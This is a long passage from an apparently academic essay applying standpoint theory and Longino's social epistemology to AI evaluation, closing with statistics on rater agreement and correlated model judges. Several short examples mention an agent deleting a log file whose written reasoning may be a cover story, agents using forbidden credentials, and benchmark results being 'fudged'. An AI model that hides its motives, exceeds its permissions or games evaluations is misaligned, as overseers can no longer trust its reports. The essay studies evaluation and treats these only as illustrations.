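The same difficulty prompts the charge of relativism, which Harding rejects. She accepts that people hold different beliefs, but denies that conflicting beliefs can be equally true, just as the earth cannot be both flat and round. In her view, relativism appeals mainly to dominant groups under pressure, who would rather concede that a critic's claims are "valid for you" than give up their own.

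Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, thinks Harding's reply defeats only a crude form of relativism. Harding rejects the idea that all ways of justifying beliefs are equally good, but relativism as Ashton defines it requires only that nobody can rank them from a neutral position. If all justification depends on a socially situated perspective, so does the justification for preferring one perspective to another. Ashton accepts this conclusion and considers it harmless.

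The lack of a neutral referee is harmless when the people in a dispute share enough standards to settle it. A developer and a religious organisation may disagree about politics and still agree that a hundred recorded uses of a phrase as an insult show that it is one. Where they share too little, Ashton's argument means neither side can appeal to a neutral referee. Kukla's earlier *Objectivity and Perspective in Empirical Knowledge* (2006) suggests what they should do then. Some people can have good reasons for a belief that others can't yet appreciate because they lack the right experience. Making such reasons accessible to everyone remains an ideal that should guide inquiry and communication. A member of the religious organisation who recognises an insult can therefore be right before she has convinced anyone, but she should still try to help others see it.

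### Who counts as marginal?

The philosopher Susan Haack (1993), in Partisan Review, mocked the idea that oppression brings insight. If it did, she wrote, the most oppressed people, some of whom are men, would have the most insight, rather than the affluent, well-educated Western women who mostly make the claim. She added that oppressors control the information that reaches the people they oppress, which suggests that oppression hinders insight.

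Both points are strong objections to the view that oppression automatically makes people wiser, but Harding doesn't hold that view. She says no single kind of woman's life is the right starting point, and useful starting points often conflict. Someone who lacks information can still raise a good question, as the members did about the extremism warnings. But Haack's second point is still a useful warning to developers, because an outside group that can't see training data or system logs will miss a great deal, however well it knows its own situation.

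Michaelian finds a related fault in much of Harding's work and in the research she draws on, where it is often unclear who "the marginalized" are. In the chatbot case, the religion may be a minority in the developer's country but the majority in a neighbouring one, where its leaders harass other faiths. Within the minority, young women may have less say than the elders. A woman who has left the religion might call "they do what their elders tell them" a fair description of what drove her out. Current members are the marginal group when the issue is insults from outsiders, but she may be when the issue is pressure from elders. A developer that consults only the official religious organisation will hear mostly from people who are marginalized as members of the religion but hold power within it.

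Haack's deeper worry is that standpoint theory invites researchers to let politics decide what is true. Scientists may never be completely free of prejudice, but it doesn't follow that prejudice should be allowed to decide which theory they accept. She also attacks the "passes for" fallacy, her name for the argument that the very idea of evidence is humbug because much of what passes for evidence isn't evidence.

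Michaelian reads Harding as saying that political commitments can lead researchers to better hypotheses, not that they may dictate which results to accept. On that reading, Harding and Haack are closer than their tone suggests. Haack grants that political pressure has sometimes made scientists see the relevance of evidence they had ignored, and that competing prejudices can weaken one another. She adds that diversity of preconceptions isn't the same as proportional representation of groups, since members of a group don't all think alike, and Harding could accept this. Haack also says that science still needs some way to exclude cranks. They still disagree about whether researchers should aim at social justice as well as truth. Once the ratings have been collected, Haack's position is stronger, because values can't replace evidence, as Douglas also holds.

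### When deference becomes an excuse

Tilton mainly criticises a mistake that sympathetic people make. They hold that only members of a marginalised group can reach that group's standpoint, and that people without it face serious limits on what they can know, so members of dominant groups can never understand other people's oppression well. She calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. One of her examples is the philosopher Kate Manne, whose book on misogyny concentrates on women like herself. Manne explained that she would inevitably make a mess of it if she went further.

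Tilton argues that the thesis works as an excuse, even though it sounds humble. If privileged people can't know better, nobody can blame them for not knowing, and the work of explaining falls to those who already have the least time and power. Much research on ignorance also suggests that people protect themselves from uncomfortable knowledge, which would be unnecessary if they couldn't acquire it.

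Her counterexample is a pair of white American feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published an influential book on rape that, as Angela Davis pointed out, relied on the myth that black men are especially likely to be rapists. Three years earlier Gerda Lerner had attacked the same myth, and she credited black women with seeing through it first. Being white probably made Brownmiller's mistake easier, but it didn't force her to make it. Historical examples like these can show that people are able to avoid such mistakes, but not how often they do or how much work it takes.

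In a laboratory, an engineer might use this excuse to send every question about religion to an advisory panel and ship whatever it approves. He would never learn why "simple people" is an insult, so he wouldn't notice if a later model used a new version of it. Tilton would have him read what members have written, talk to some of them and question his own assumptions. Standpoints come in degrees, so doing even some of this work helps.

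The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes an opposite danger, which she calls "loving, knowing ignorance". An engineer who has read two books and had one pleasant meeting may trust his own judgement too much, and his good intentions will make the mistake harder for him to see. Tilton takes this danger seriously but gives no test for when someone has done enough. She also notes that moral reasons for letting others speak are separate from claims about what a person can know.

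### Can the advantage be measured?

Michaelian proposes treating a standpoint as a way of forming beliefs, which anyone can use, and a privileged standpoint as one that is reliable. Philosophers use "reliable" here to mean that a process tends to produce true beliefs, which is closer to what testers call validity.

No process is reliable everywhere, so anyone who claims an advantage for one has to say in which environment it holds, on which topics, and over which rival process. For example, "Members of the religion are better judges" is too vague to test until it is narrowed to something like "Members raised in this country recognise more local taunts than crowdworkers with the same instructions."

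Even a precise claim may have no simple verdict. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 replies contain an established taunt. Members flag 80 of these and 45 of the other 900 replies, so they make 65 mistakes (20 misses and 45 false alarms). Crowdworkers flag 50 of the taunts and nine of the other replies, so they make 59 mistakes (50 misses and nine false alarms). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, crowdworkers do slightly better. If a missed taunt is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, members do better.

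Michaelian partly anticipates this. He argues that a process's worth depends on how useful its true beliefs are as well as how many it produces, so a process that answers questions people care about may be better than one that is more often right about trivia. He adds that usefulness can make a true belief more valuable but can't make up for a belief being false.

The developer also needs independent evidence of which replies contain a taunt, such as recorded uses of the phrase. If it instead treats the members' majority view as the correct answer, members will score well by definition and the experiment will prove nothing.

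Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as accountability to what is real, and reports that standpoint theorists consider it at least partly an empirical question which standpoint is best for an inquiry. Harding (2015), in *Objectivity for sciences from below*, claims that starting research from the daily lives of vulnerable groups can make it more reliable and better at prediction. Michaelian finds much of the evidence for such claims fairly persuasive, but thinks the claims need to be far more precise before anyone can assess them properly.

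### What evaluators should expect to find

If the theory is right, people affected by a system should notice harms that others miss. A fair test would compare them with an equal number of outsiders given the same time and instructions, because extra testers of any background will probably find something new. It would count only distinct harms confirmed by independent evidence, since a group could produce a longer list by complaining more. On Harding's version, the gain should be largest when affected people help choose the questions and prompts. Asking them only to rate finished replies treats their lives as a source of answers, which Harding did not claim they were.

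The gain should also depend on the topic. Members of the religion should do much better than outsiders on taunts and on the extremism warnings, but no better at checking whether an agent used forbidden credentials. If they did better at everything by the same amount, a more ordinary explanation, such as higher motivation, would be more likely. Tilton warns against deciding where the advantage lies without empirical evidence, because ideology can affect that judgement too. Evaluators should therefore include a few topics on which they expect no difference.

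Finally, identity alone should not predict well what someone finds. Members should vary considerably, and those who have handled complaints or studied prejudice against the religion should find more than those who haven't. A developer could check this by comparing members and outsiders, each with and without serious preparation. On familiar taunts, where a perspective is enough, unprepared members should still do better than unprepared outsiders. On subtler patterns, preparation should help both groups, and well-prepared outsiders should do better than unprepared members. If preparation made no difference and membership explained almost all the variation, that would count against the claim that standpoints are achieved and make the view Tilton calls an excuse more plausible.

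## Objectivity as a property of communities

An evaluator who does everything Harding asks will still hold some assumptions she has never noticed. Helen Longino accepts this limit and argues, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001), that objectivity belongs to communities whose members criticise one another effectively. On this view, a one-sided evaluator can still contribute to objective work, provided others can catch what she misses.

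### Why evidence needs critics

Longino's argument starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino explains that data may consist of correlations while the hypothesis says that one thing causes another, and logic alone can't establish causation from correlation. People cross the gap with background assumptions. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* gives the example of a hormone that tends to occur with a certain behaviour. Only someone who assumes that hormones control such processes, rather than being by-products of them, can treat this correlation as evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour.

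Evaluators rely on assumptions in the same way. Suppose an agent deletes a log file during a task, after writing reasoning that mentions a full disk. An evaluator who assumes that written reasoning reveals why a model acts will see an innocent mistake. A colleague who assumes that models sometimes write reasoning to satisfy a reader won't treat it as evidence of innocence, and may suspect a cover story. More logs may help, but both evaluators will need assumptions to interpret those too.

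Some sociologists of science concluded from such gaps that truth and good reasoning are irrelevant to understanding what scientists accept. Longino thinks observation and logic are necessary for justifying a claim but not sufficient. People rarely state the assumptions they take for granted, so somebody who doesn't share them has to point them out. Justifying a claim therefore means testing it against data and also exposing the data, the reasoning and the assumptions to criticism from several points of view.

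Longino would therefore bring in people with different values, whereas the value-free ideal requires researchers to keep theirs out of the laboratory. She doesn't think anyone should reject a well-supported theory because it has ugly social consequences, but she does think those consequences give someone a good reason to develop a rival that fits the evidence equally well. People understand more if the rival succeeds, and even if it fails, the original theory has survived a harder test.

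### What an observer would look for

Criticism is useless if a company invites complaints but files them unread, or if the most senior person wins every argument. Longino therefore sets four norms that a community must meet for its agreement to count as knowledge. An outsider could check whether a group that evaluates AI systems meets each one.

There must be publicly recognised venues, such as peer review, for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. An observer would ask where someone who doubts the chatbot's 4% rate could publish that doubt, and whether people who rely on the figure would come across it. She would also check what critics can see, because if the developer publishes only the 4%, outsiders can criticise the conclusion but not the rating instructions behind it.

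Longino also asks for uptake, which means that a community must change its beliefs over time in response to criticism, not just tolerate it. An observer could compare successive versions of a test and look for definitions that the developer rewrote, results it withdrew and objections it answered in writing. Uptake doesn't require the developer to accept every objection. If a critic shows only that an assumption lacks firm support, Longino lets the community keep it, as long as members admit that it is open to doubt and lower their confidence in it. A developer could therefore show uptake by reporting a wider margin of error.

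A community's shared public standards, which include the aims of its research, its methods and its ethical rules, determine which criticisms matter. Members only have to answer criticism that bears on their aims. An observer would look for written definitions and thresholds dated before the results. Longino adds that people who reject some of a community's standards may still judge whether it meets them. For example, a religious organisation could think the 5% limit far too lax and still show that the developer broke it.

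The most disputed norm is tempered equality of intellectual authority. Agreement has to come from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, not from anyone's political or economic power. Longino calls it "tempered" because she doesn't want to give everyone the same authority on every subject, regardless of their training or record. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), adds that people can lose equal standing if they fail to respond to criticism. An observer could follow similar objections from an employee, a contractor and an outside group to see which were answered, and ask whether anyone risked a job or access to the model by objecting.

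The philosopher Philip Kitcher admires Longino's positive proposal, but in *The Third Way* (2002) he complains that she barely explains how to temper equality so that the uninformed don't outvote the informed. This leaves a gap for anyone who wants to use the norm as a checklist. An evaluation team could fill part of it by hiding critics' names from whoever decides which objections deserve a reply, so that expertise counts through the quality of the objection.

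### Two ways to staff a team

Longino wants inquiry to include many perspectives under fair rules, without privileging any of them, while Harding wants it to begin from the lives of marginalized people. Which approach a developer follows would affect whom it hires.

Suppose the chatbot's developer has six places on its evaluation team. Following Longino, it might choose a member of the religion, someone who has left it, a linguist, a tester from a rival company, an engineer who trained the chatbot and a civil-liberties lawyer who thinks people should be free to mock any doctrine. The aim is for the six to share as few assumptions as possible. The developer would also need rules for their discussions, so that the engineer, who knows most about the system, can't simply end one.

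If the developer followed Harding, it would consult members of the religion first. It would then fill most of the places with people who have studied or fought prejudice against the religion, and ask them to investigate the developer as well as the chatbot. The lawyer might still get a place, but wouldn't set the agenda.

Each team would probably miss something that the other would catch. Harding's team would hear early about the extremism warnings. On Longino's team, the one current member would have to think to mention them and then persuade five colleagues that they mattered. But Longino's team would argue about whether mocking a doctrine demeans believers, while everyone on Harding's team might take for granted that it does. Longino's advice is also easier to apply to hidden misalignment, because a developer can hire people who disagree about what written reasoning reveals, but it is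 hard to say whose life counts as marginal there.

Kitcher gives a reason to combine the two approaches, although he discusses only Longino. He points out that excluding people causes two separate problems. First, a community may never consider the right hypothesis, because the people likely to think of it are absent. Before women entered primatology in large numbers in the 1970s, researchers who studied dominance concentrated on aggression between males. Female primatologists showed that apparently subordinate males often reproduced successfully by befriending females. Second, a community's results may be true but serve only some people's interests, as when medical research neglects infectious diseases that kill huge numbers of people in poor countries.

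Kitcher wants to include researchers with the missing viewpoints when hypotheses are missing, and to change the institutions that distribute funding when research neglects some people's interests. For the chatbot, this suggests having a mixed team like Longino's run the tests and giving members of the religion a say in what the developer pays to test.

### How evaluations lose disagreement

Even a well-chosen team achieves little if its procedures discard its disagreements. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use "perspectival homogenization" to mean the unjustified exclusion or weakening of relevant disagreement in any part of designing, evaluating or aligning an AI system. A majority vote discards the minority's labels, while a weighted average may only dilute them. Disagreement can also be lost before the rating starts,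 through the choice of raters, or afterwards, if the developer publishes final labels with no record of who objected.

They treat this not only as a cause of bad products but also as a fault in the procedure that teams should look for at every stage. One reason they give is that the team collecting ratings often can't see or control how other teams later use them, but it can control how it handles disagreement.

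Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think all disagreement is worth keeping, so their definition depends heavily on "relevant" and "unjustifiably". They use four lines of research to say when disagreement helps:

- Research on diverse groups suggests that people from different backgrounds bring different knowledge and make fewer of the same mistakes. They also expect to disagree, so they prepare better and share information that similar people would assume everyone had. The gains depend on a culture in which people feel free to speak, and they are largest in tasks that are complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge. Routine tasks may gain little.
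- Standpoint theory gives reasons to preserve the judgements of people who have achieved a standpoint. Since belonging to a marginalized group isn't enough for that, Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community experts and advocacy groups.
- Studies of argument suggest that people who meet opposition look harder for evidence and examine the other side's case more closely. Groups that disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.
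- Work on higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good one's own evidence or reasoning is, treats disagreement as a warning. If a trusted colleague has much less faith in a hate-speech classifier, that is a reason to lower one's own confidence in it.

These benefits extend beyond matters of taste and politics to matters of fact. In one of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with a model's output. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so a majority vote would discard her finding even though it is correct. They would learn of the risk if the procedure required her to give a reason as well as a rating.

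The framework predicts when disagreement should help AI evaluation, but gives weaker evidence that it does. Much of the research behind it concerns human groups doing other work, and Fazelpour and Fleisher report no experiment of their own. Their recommendations also conflict, because raters who have discussed a case no longer give independent opinions about it. A team could keep most of the benefits of both independent opinions and discussion by collecting private ratings before the discussion, collecting ratings again afterward, and publishing both sets.

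### Dissenters who are bigoted, paid or in bad faith

In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino says that a community must cultivate dissenting voices as well as refrain from discounting them. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, argues that this would seem to oblige scientists to cultivate racist colleagues, even Nazi race scientists. Longino's defenders usually answer that the norm of uptake applies to critics too. In their view, racist scientists have failed to address criticism of their work and so are no longer entitled to a hearing.

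Hicks finds this answer inadequate because working out who has ignored whom takes long technical study, and the accused can make the same complaint about their critics. The answer also gives the wrong reason, in Hicks's view, by treating racism as objectionable only because it interferes with research. Hicks would marginalize racist and sexist research on moral grounds alone. The philosopher Kristina Rolin had argued, in terms closer to Longino's own, that racist ideologies violate tempered equality because they deny people intellectual authority based on who they are.

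Rolin's reply suits an evaluation team better, because colleagues can observe the conduct it rules out. A rater who thinks the religion is false can stay on the team, but dismissing a colleague's reports because she belongs to it breaks a rule that everyone's criticism depends on. Hicks is right that a developer can refuse for moral reasons to employ a bigot, but a developer free to exclude people for their values could also use that freedom against awkward critics.

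In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller doubts that Longino's norms can handle paid dissent, such as the research and advocacy that tobacco companies funded from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, which denied the harms of smoking. His reason is that someone still has to judge whether the dissenters' concerns are genuine and when a community may stop answering them. He does not think motives settle the matter, because scientists have many motives and bad faith is hard to identify.

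Miller proposes three other signs, any one of which is enough to make dissent inappropriate. The dissent may come from a politically illegitimate process, for example one that relies on massive lobbying. It may expose people to unfair risks if it turns out to be wrong. Or it may use standards of evidence that would prevent anyone from learning anything or that rule out an unwelcome result in advance. In one of his examples, an industry researcher found that almost all the ladybirds that ate genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and called the corn safe for ladybirds.

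Evaluators can use the sign about evidence most easily, because it shows up in test records. Anyone with those records could see, for example, that a chatbot turned contemptuous at the tenth message and that its developer's later tests all ended at the ninth. The sign about unfair risks is less convincing, since a claim that would expose people to unfair risks if false may still be true. Miller replies that value judgements shape which claims researchers accept, so bad ones lead to flawed claims. That seems a good reason to demand more evidence before acting on a claim, but not to stop examining it.

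Hearing everyone can also put onlookers at risk. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, argues that philosophers have neglected the risks to onlookers of engaging with people such as climate-change deniers. A developer could limit these risks by answering a paid critic fully in writing and reopening the matter only for new evidence. This seems compatible with Longino's norms, which require a response to criticism but not endless responses.

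### Who sets the standards?

If critics must appeal to shared standards, whoever writes the standards can settle in advance which criticisms will succeed. Longino answers that standards are open to criticism too, and that people can challenge one while temporarily holding others fixed. She includes even simplicity, which many philosophers treat as a mark of a good theory in any field. Some feminist scholars instead prefer theories that give equal importance to different kinds of things, and she doubts that either preference leads to truth in every context.

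Several sets of standards may survive such criticism. For example, the two rules for combining ratings produced different rates of demeaning replies for the chatbot, and both rates can be correct. Kitcher and Longino both compare scientific results to maps. People choose what a map should show and how precisely, but the map can still be wrong. A release decision, however, needs a single answer. Longino concedes that some questions must be settled, such as how long materials in a nuclear waste store will last. She leaves how to settle them to others and recommends Rudner's work on the consequences of error as a starting point.

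Longino's answer works only if people who challenge a standard have some chance of changing it. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that AI research is caught in a closed cycle, in which the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them and profit from their adoption. High benchmark scores bring a company customers, prestige and influence, which help it decide what the field measures next. Citing Longino, Branford and Kraft conclude that the current arrangements prevent objectivity because less powerful researchers and users have too little part in them.

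Branford and Kraft also consider the arrangements unjust, and borrow four categories from the political theorist Iris Marion Young to explain why. Large companies use the whole field's work on benchmarks for their own benefit (exploitation). Laboratories without much computing power, and researchers who work on less widely used languages, are overlooked (marginalisation). Users and many researchers can't contest the tests that govern their choices (powerlessness), and one group's idea of good behaviour is treated as a neutral standard (cultural imperialism). They don't think anyone designed this system to do harm, but they call the injustice avoidable because powerful companies could change it and haven't.

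Two cases support the charge of self-interest. In the first, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The two organizations kept the partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. In the second, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

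LeCun's remark is an admission of manipulation. The FrontierMath case shows a concealed conflict of interest, but not that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was false. Branford and Kraft themselves say that widespread intentional misconduct would be hard, if not impossible, to prove. They also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition. This is a serious weakness, but a university team with no commercial interest could make the same mistake.

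The cycle is also less closed than they suggest. Outside mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and anyone can publish a new benchmark, although few become influential. OpenAI itself has published evidence that leading models had been trained on material from SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark on which developers compete. So the claim that current arrangements "prevent" objectivity is too strong. On Longino's account, unequal power makes a community less objective, but some criticism still gets through. Branford and Kraft's strongest claim is that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders from taking part. But a model with an inflated mathematics score may still be very good at mathematics, and people can check by giving it new problems.

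Branford and Kraft's argument fits in-house alignment evaluations better than it fits mathematics. A developer that writes a test for hidden misalignment, runs it and interprets the result carries out most of the evaluation cycle by itself, and outsiders can't check the answer by setting a few new problems. They want regulators to provide places where affected people can debate and contest evaluations, and they want communities to run some evaluations of their own. This would give more people a say, but Branford and Kraft offer no direct evidence that it would also make the results more accurate.

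### Meeting every norm and still being wrong

Longino doesn't claim that her norms guarantee truth. Like Harding, she recognizes that assumptions everybody shares can escape notice. She adds that good procedures for criticism may even strengthen such an assumption, because it has survived a process that members trust. If every evaluator believed that written reasoning reveals a model's motives, they could publish everything, answer every critic and still misread the deleted log file.

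Longino therefore calls a claim justified in a narrow sense if it has survived criticism from every perspective available inside the community, and in a broad sense if it has also survived criticism from every perspective outside. No community can meet the broad standard, because some of the relevant critics live far away or haven't been born. It can only invite criticism from other communities and treat its assumptions as provisional. Alignment evaluators, for example, might invite criticism from security engineers, psychologists who study deception and auditors from other industries.

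A harder objection is that responding to criticism can itself lead a community astray. The philosopher Miriam Solomon focuses less on discussion than on how biases are spread across a community. In her view, a stubborn researcher may help science by holding on to a theory that explains something its rivals can't. Kevin Zollman's mathematical models, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, support a similar view. He compared networks of researchers trying to find the better of competing hypotheses. Those who shared results only with two neighbours in a ring were the most likely to agree on the right one. When everyone shared results with everyone else, they sometimes settled permanently on the wrong one, because a few misleading early results reached the whole group at once. Zollman thinks something like this happened when doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach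 ulcers.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner later showed that this effect nearly disappears when the network is larger or one hypothesis is clearly better. The lesson is therefore limited, but it may still apply to alignment evaluation, where few groups do the work and rival explanations of a model's behaviour can be hard to tell apart. If those groups agree quickly, it may be only because they have all seen the same early results.

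## When agreement among evaluators is evidence

Researchers who label data often have no correct answers to check the labels against. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that they instead have several people label the same material separately, following the same written instructions, and check whether the labels match. If each item has only one correct label, a mismatch means at least one rater made a mistake.

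Matching labels are weaker evidence, because careless raters sometimes match by accident and careful ones sometimes make the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Accidental agreement is most common when one label is rare. Artstein gives the example of a text with about 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which are used to report that a gene has a new name. Two people who each marked 200 places, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the text.

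The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed a statistic, now called Krippendorff's alpha, that corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Artstein reports that computational linguists generally want at least 0.8, though they accept somewhat lower values for some purposes.

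Suppose two raters label 100 of the chatbot's replies. Both say "safe" on 90 of them. Each rater also says "unsafe" on five replies that the other calls safe. They disagree on ten replies out of 100, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. For the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 200 labels in a bag, 190 of them "safe" and ten "unsafe", and drawing two at random. The probability that they differ is

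2 × (190 × 10) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.0955.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.0955, or about −0.05, even though the raters agree on 90% of the replies.

Two labels drawn at random from that bag would match about 90.5% of the time, nearly always because both were "safe". The two raters agreed slightly less often than that, which explains the odd result. Their labels show that both think unsafe replies are rare, but not that either can recognise one. If both had flagged the same four replies and each had flagged one that the other didn't, agreement would have risen only to 98%, but alpha would have risen to 0.79. In a sample where half the labels were "unsafe", 90% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.80.

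Model judges show the same pattern. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether each of six judges gave the same verdicts when answers appeared in six languages. On answers about matters such as financial advice, Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched only 80% of the time but had an alpha of 0.58, because it used both labels often, so accidental matches were less likely. GPT-4o mini gave every answer the same verdict, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined because the expected disagreement was zero.

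Some statisticians think such corrections are unfair to raters. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts a dispute about kappa, a closely related family of statistics. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every label as a random guess, even though raters are mostly paying attention. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items being rated hardly differ. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) adds that nobody observes chance agreement directly, and that its value depends on a model of how raters would have labelled the items.

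Kraemer's answer seems right for the 100 replies. This sample can't show whether the raters are competent, and its alpha of −0.05 doesn't prove that they aren't, especially as it rests on only ten "unsafe" labels. *Exposía* (2026), on assessing academic writing, describes the same effect and uses raw agreement as its main measure, with alpha as one of several ways to find problems. A developer could publish both figures along with how often raters used each label, and could also give the raters a second sample with more suspicious replies.

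A high overall alpha can also hide poor agreement on part of the data. In one of Artstein's examples, four people rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation. Alpha was 0.786 overall but only 0.097 for the character's evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The raters could tell evasive replies from direct ones but couldn't reliably tell better evasions from worse ones. Safety raters might likewise easily separate threats from recipes but agree only by chance on subtle insults, so a developer should calculate alpha separately for borderline replies.

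### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Now suppose that each reply has a true score for how demeaning it is, and that n raters estimate it. All of them lean the same way by an amount b, their shared bias. Each also makes errors around that bias, with variance s², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging doesn't change b, because every rater has it. The variance of the sum of the raters' errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², and dividing by n² gives the second term. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, derive the same variance for judges who give yes-or-no verdicts.

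The expected squared gap between two raters with the same bias b is 2s²(1 − r), which doesn't depend on b. Raters who share a large bias therefore agree as closely as raters who have none. The table shows some results for s² = 1.

| Raters | r | b | Squared error of the average | Squared gap between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.505 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.8 |
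| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.8 |

Hiring 90 more raters of the same kind barely helps, because the error can never fall below r. Replacing the original ten with ten whose errors are less alike cuts the error by about two-thirds. Even three raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 (error 0.40) do better than any number of raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Raters with less correlated errors also disagree with each other more, so a developer that judged its panels by agreement would choose the less accurate panel.

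Diversity can also reduce b. If we replace five members of the panel in the last row, where everyone has a bias of 1, with people who have no bias, the average bias falls to 0.5. The squared error falls from 1.19 to 0.44, even though the average squared gap between raters rises from 1.8 to about 2.4. The same should happen when some members of the religion join a panel on which nobody knew the "simple people" taunt.

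Disagreement is not a good sign in itself, since raters who label at random also disagree a great deal and raise s². Adding diverse raters helps only when their errors differ from those of the existing raters and aren't much larger. Whether people's backgrounds predict their ratings well enough for that is a separate empirical question.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Model judges offer a good test because researchers can run many of them on questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

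The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. This gives about 2.2 for the panel of nine. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so a panel of similar judges could never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

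Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. This comparison favours humans, though, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from the labels of the same annotators whose majority defined the right answer. Any mistake that most of them shared therefore counted as correct.

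More accurate judges may make less independent errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five smaller models, which averaged 66% accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. The experiment doesn't identify the cause. Strong models may err together because they fail only on the hardest or most misleading pairs, but adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the weaker models, hardly changed the correlation on this test.

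Adding the five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. On a set of safety comparisons, it rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. This supports the formula's implication that less accurate judges can improve a panel if they make different mistakes. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on the first test, so the extra independence didn't always make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

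A low average correlation doesn't guarantee that agreement is reliable either. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers in another dataset so that judges who were easily swayed by the order of the responses would often be wrong together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which raised the usual estimate of how many independent judges the ten were equivalent to from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet only 79% of the verdicts with at least three-quarters support were correct. The formula behind that estimate assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation, so it can't detect a small group that fails together.

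### What if there is no true score?

The formula also assumes that a true value exists. This is reasonable when raters estimate how often an agent used forbidden credentials. There may be no true value for the mildest slights in the chatbot case, and then b has no clear meaning. Researchers treat disagreement differently depending on whether they think a true answer exists.

One approach is to treat disagreement as noise and average it away. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace this approach to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates each person's error rates and the hidden true labels together. On this view, a panel is more reliable when its combined answer is closer to the truth, and the averaging formula shows when to expect that.

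Other researchers keep the disagreement as information about the raters. Suppose 30% of a population finds each of the chatbot's replies demeaning and 70% doesn't. Two people chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time, and alpha would be about zero. But if the developer asked 1,000 randomly chosen people, it would get a figure within three percentage points of 30% about 95% of the time. Here, a result is reliable if a new sample from the same population would show about the same split, even when individual raters agree little more often than chance would predict.

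A 30 to 70 split doesn't determine whether the chatbot may say such things, so the developer still has to decide. Some people therefore treat disagreement about values as a conflict to settle by a fair procedure, such as deliberation or a voting rule that protects minorities. "More reliable" then means that people can depend on the procedure to apply published rules to every case, give those affected a hearing and stay the same when the result is awkward. Two well-run citizens' panels might reach different decisions without either being mistaken. Xu and Jurgens offer little help with choosing a procedure, because they find that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without specifying what should follow from them.

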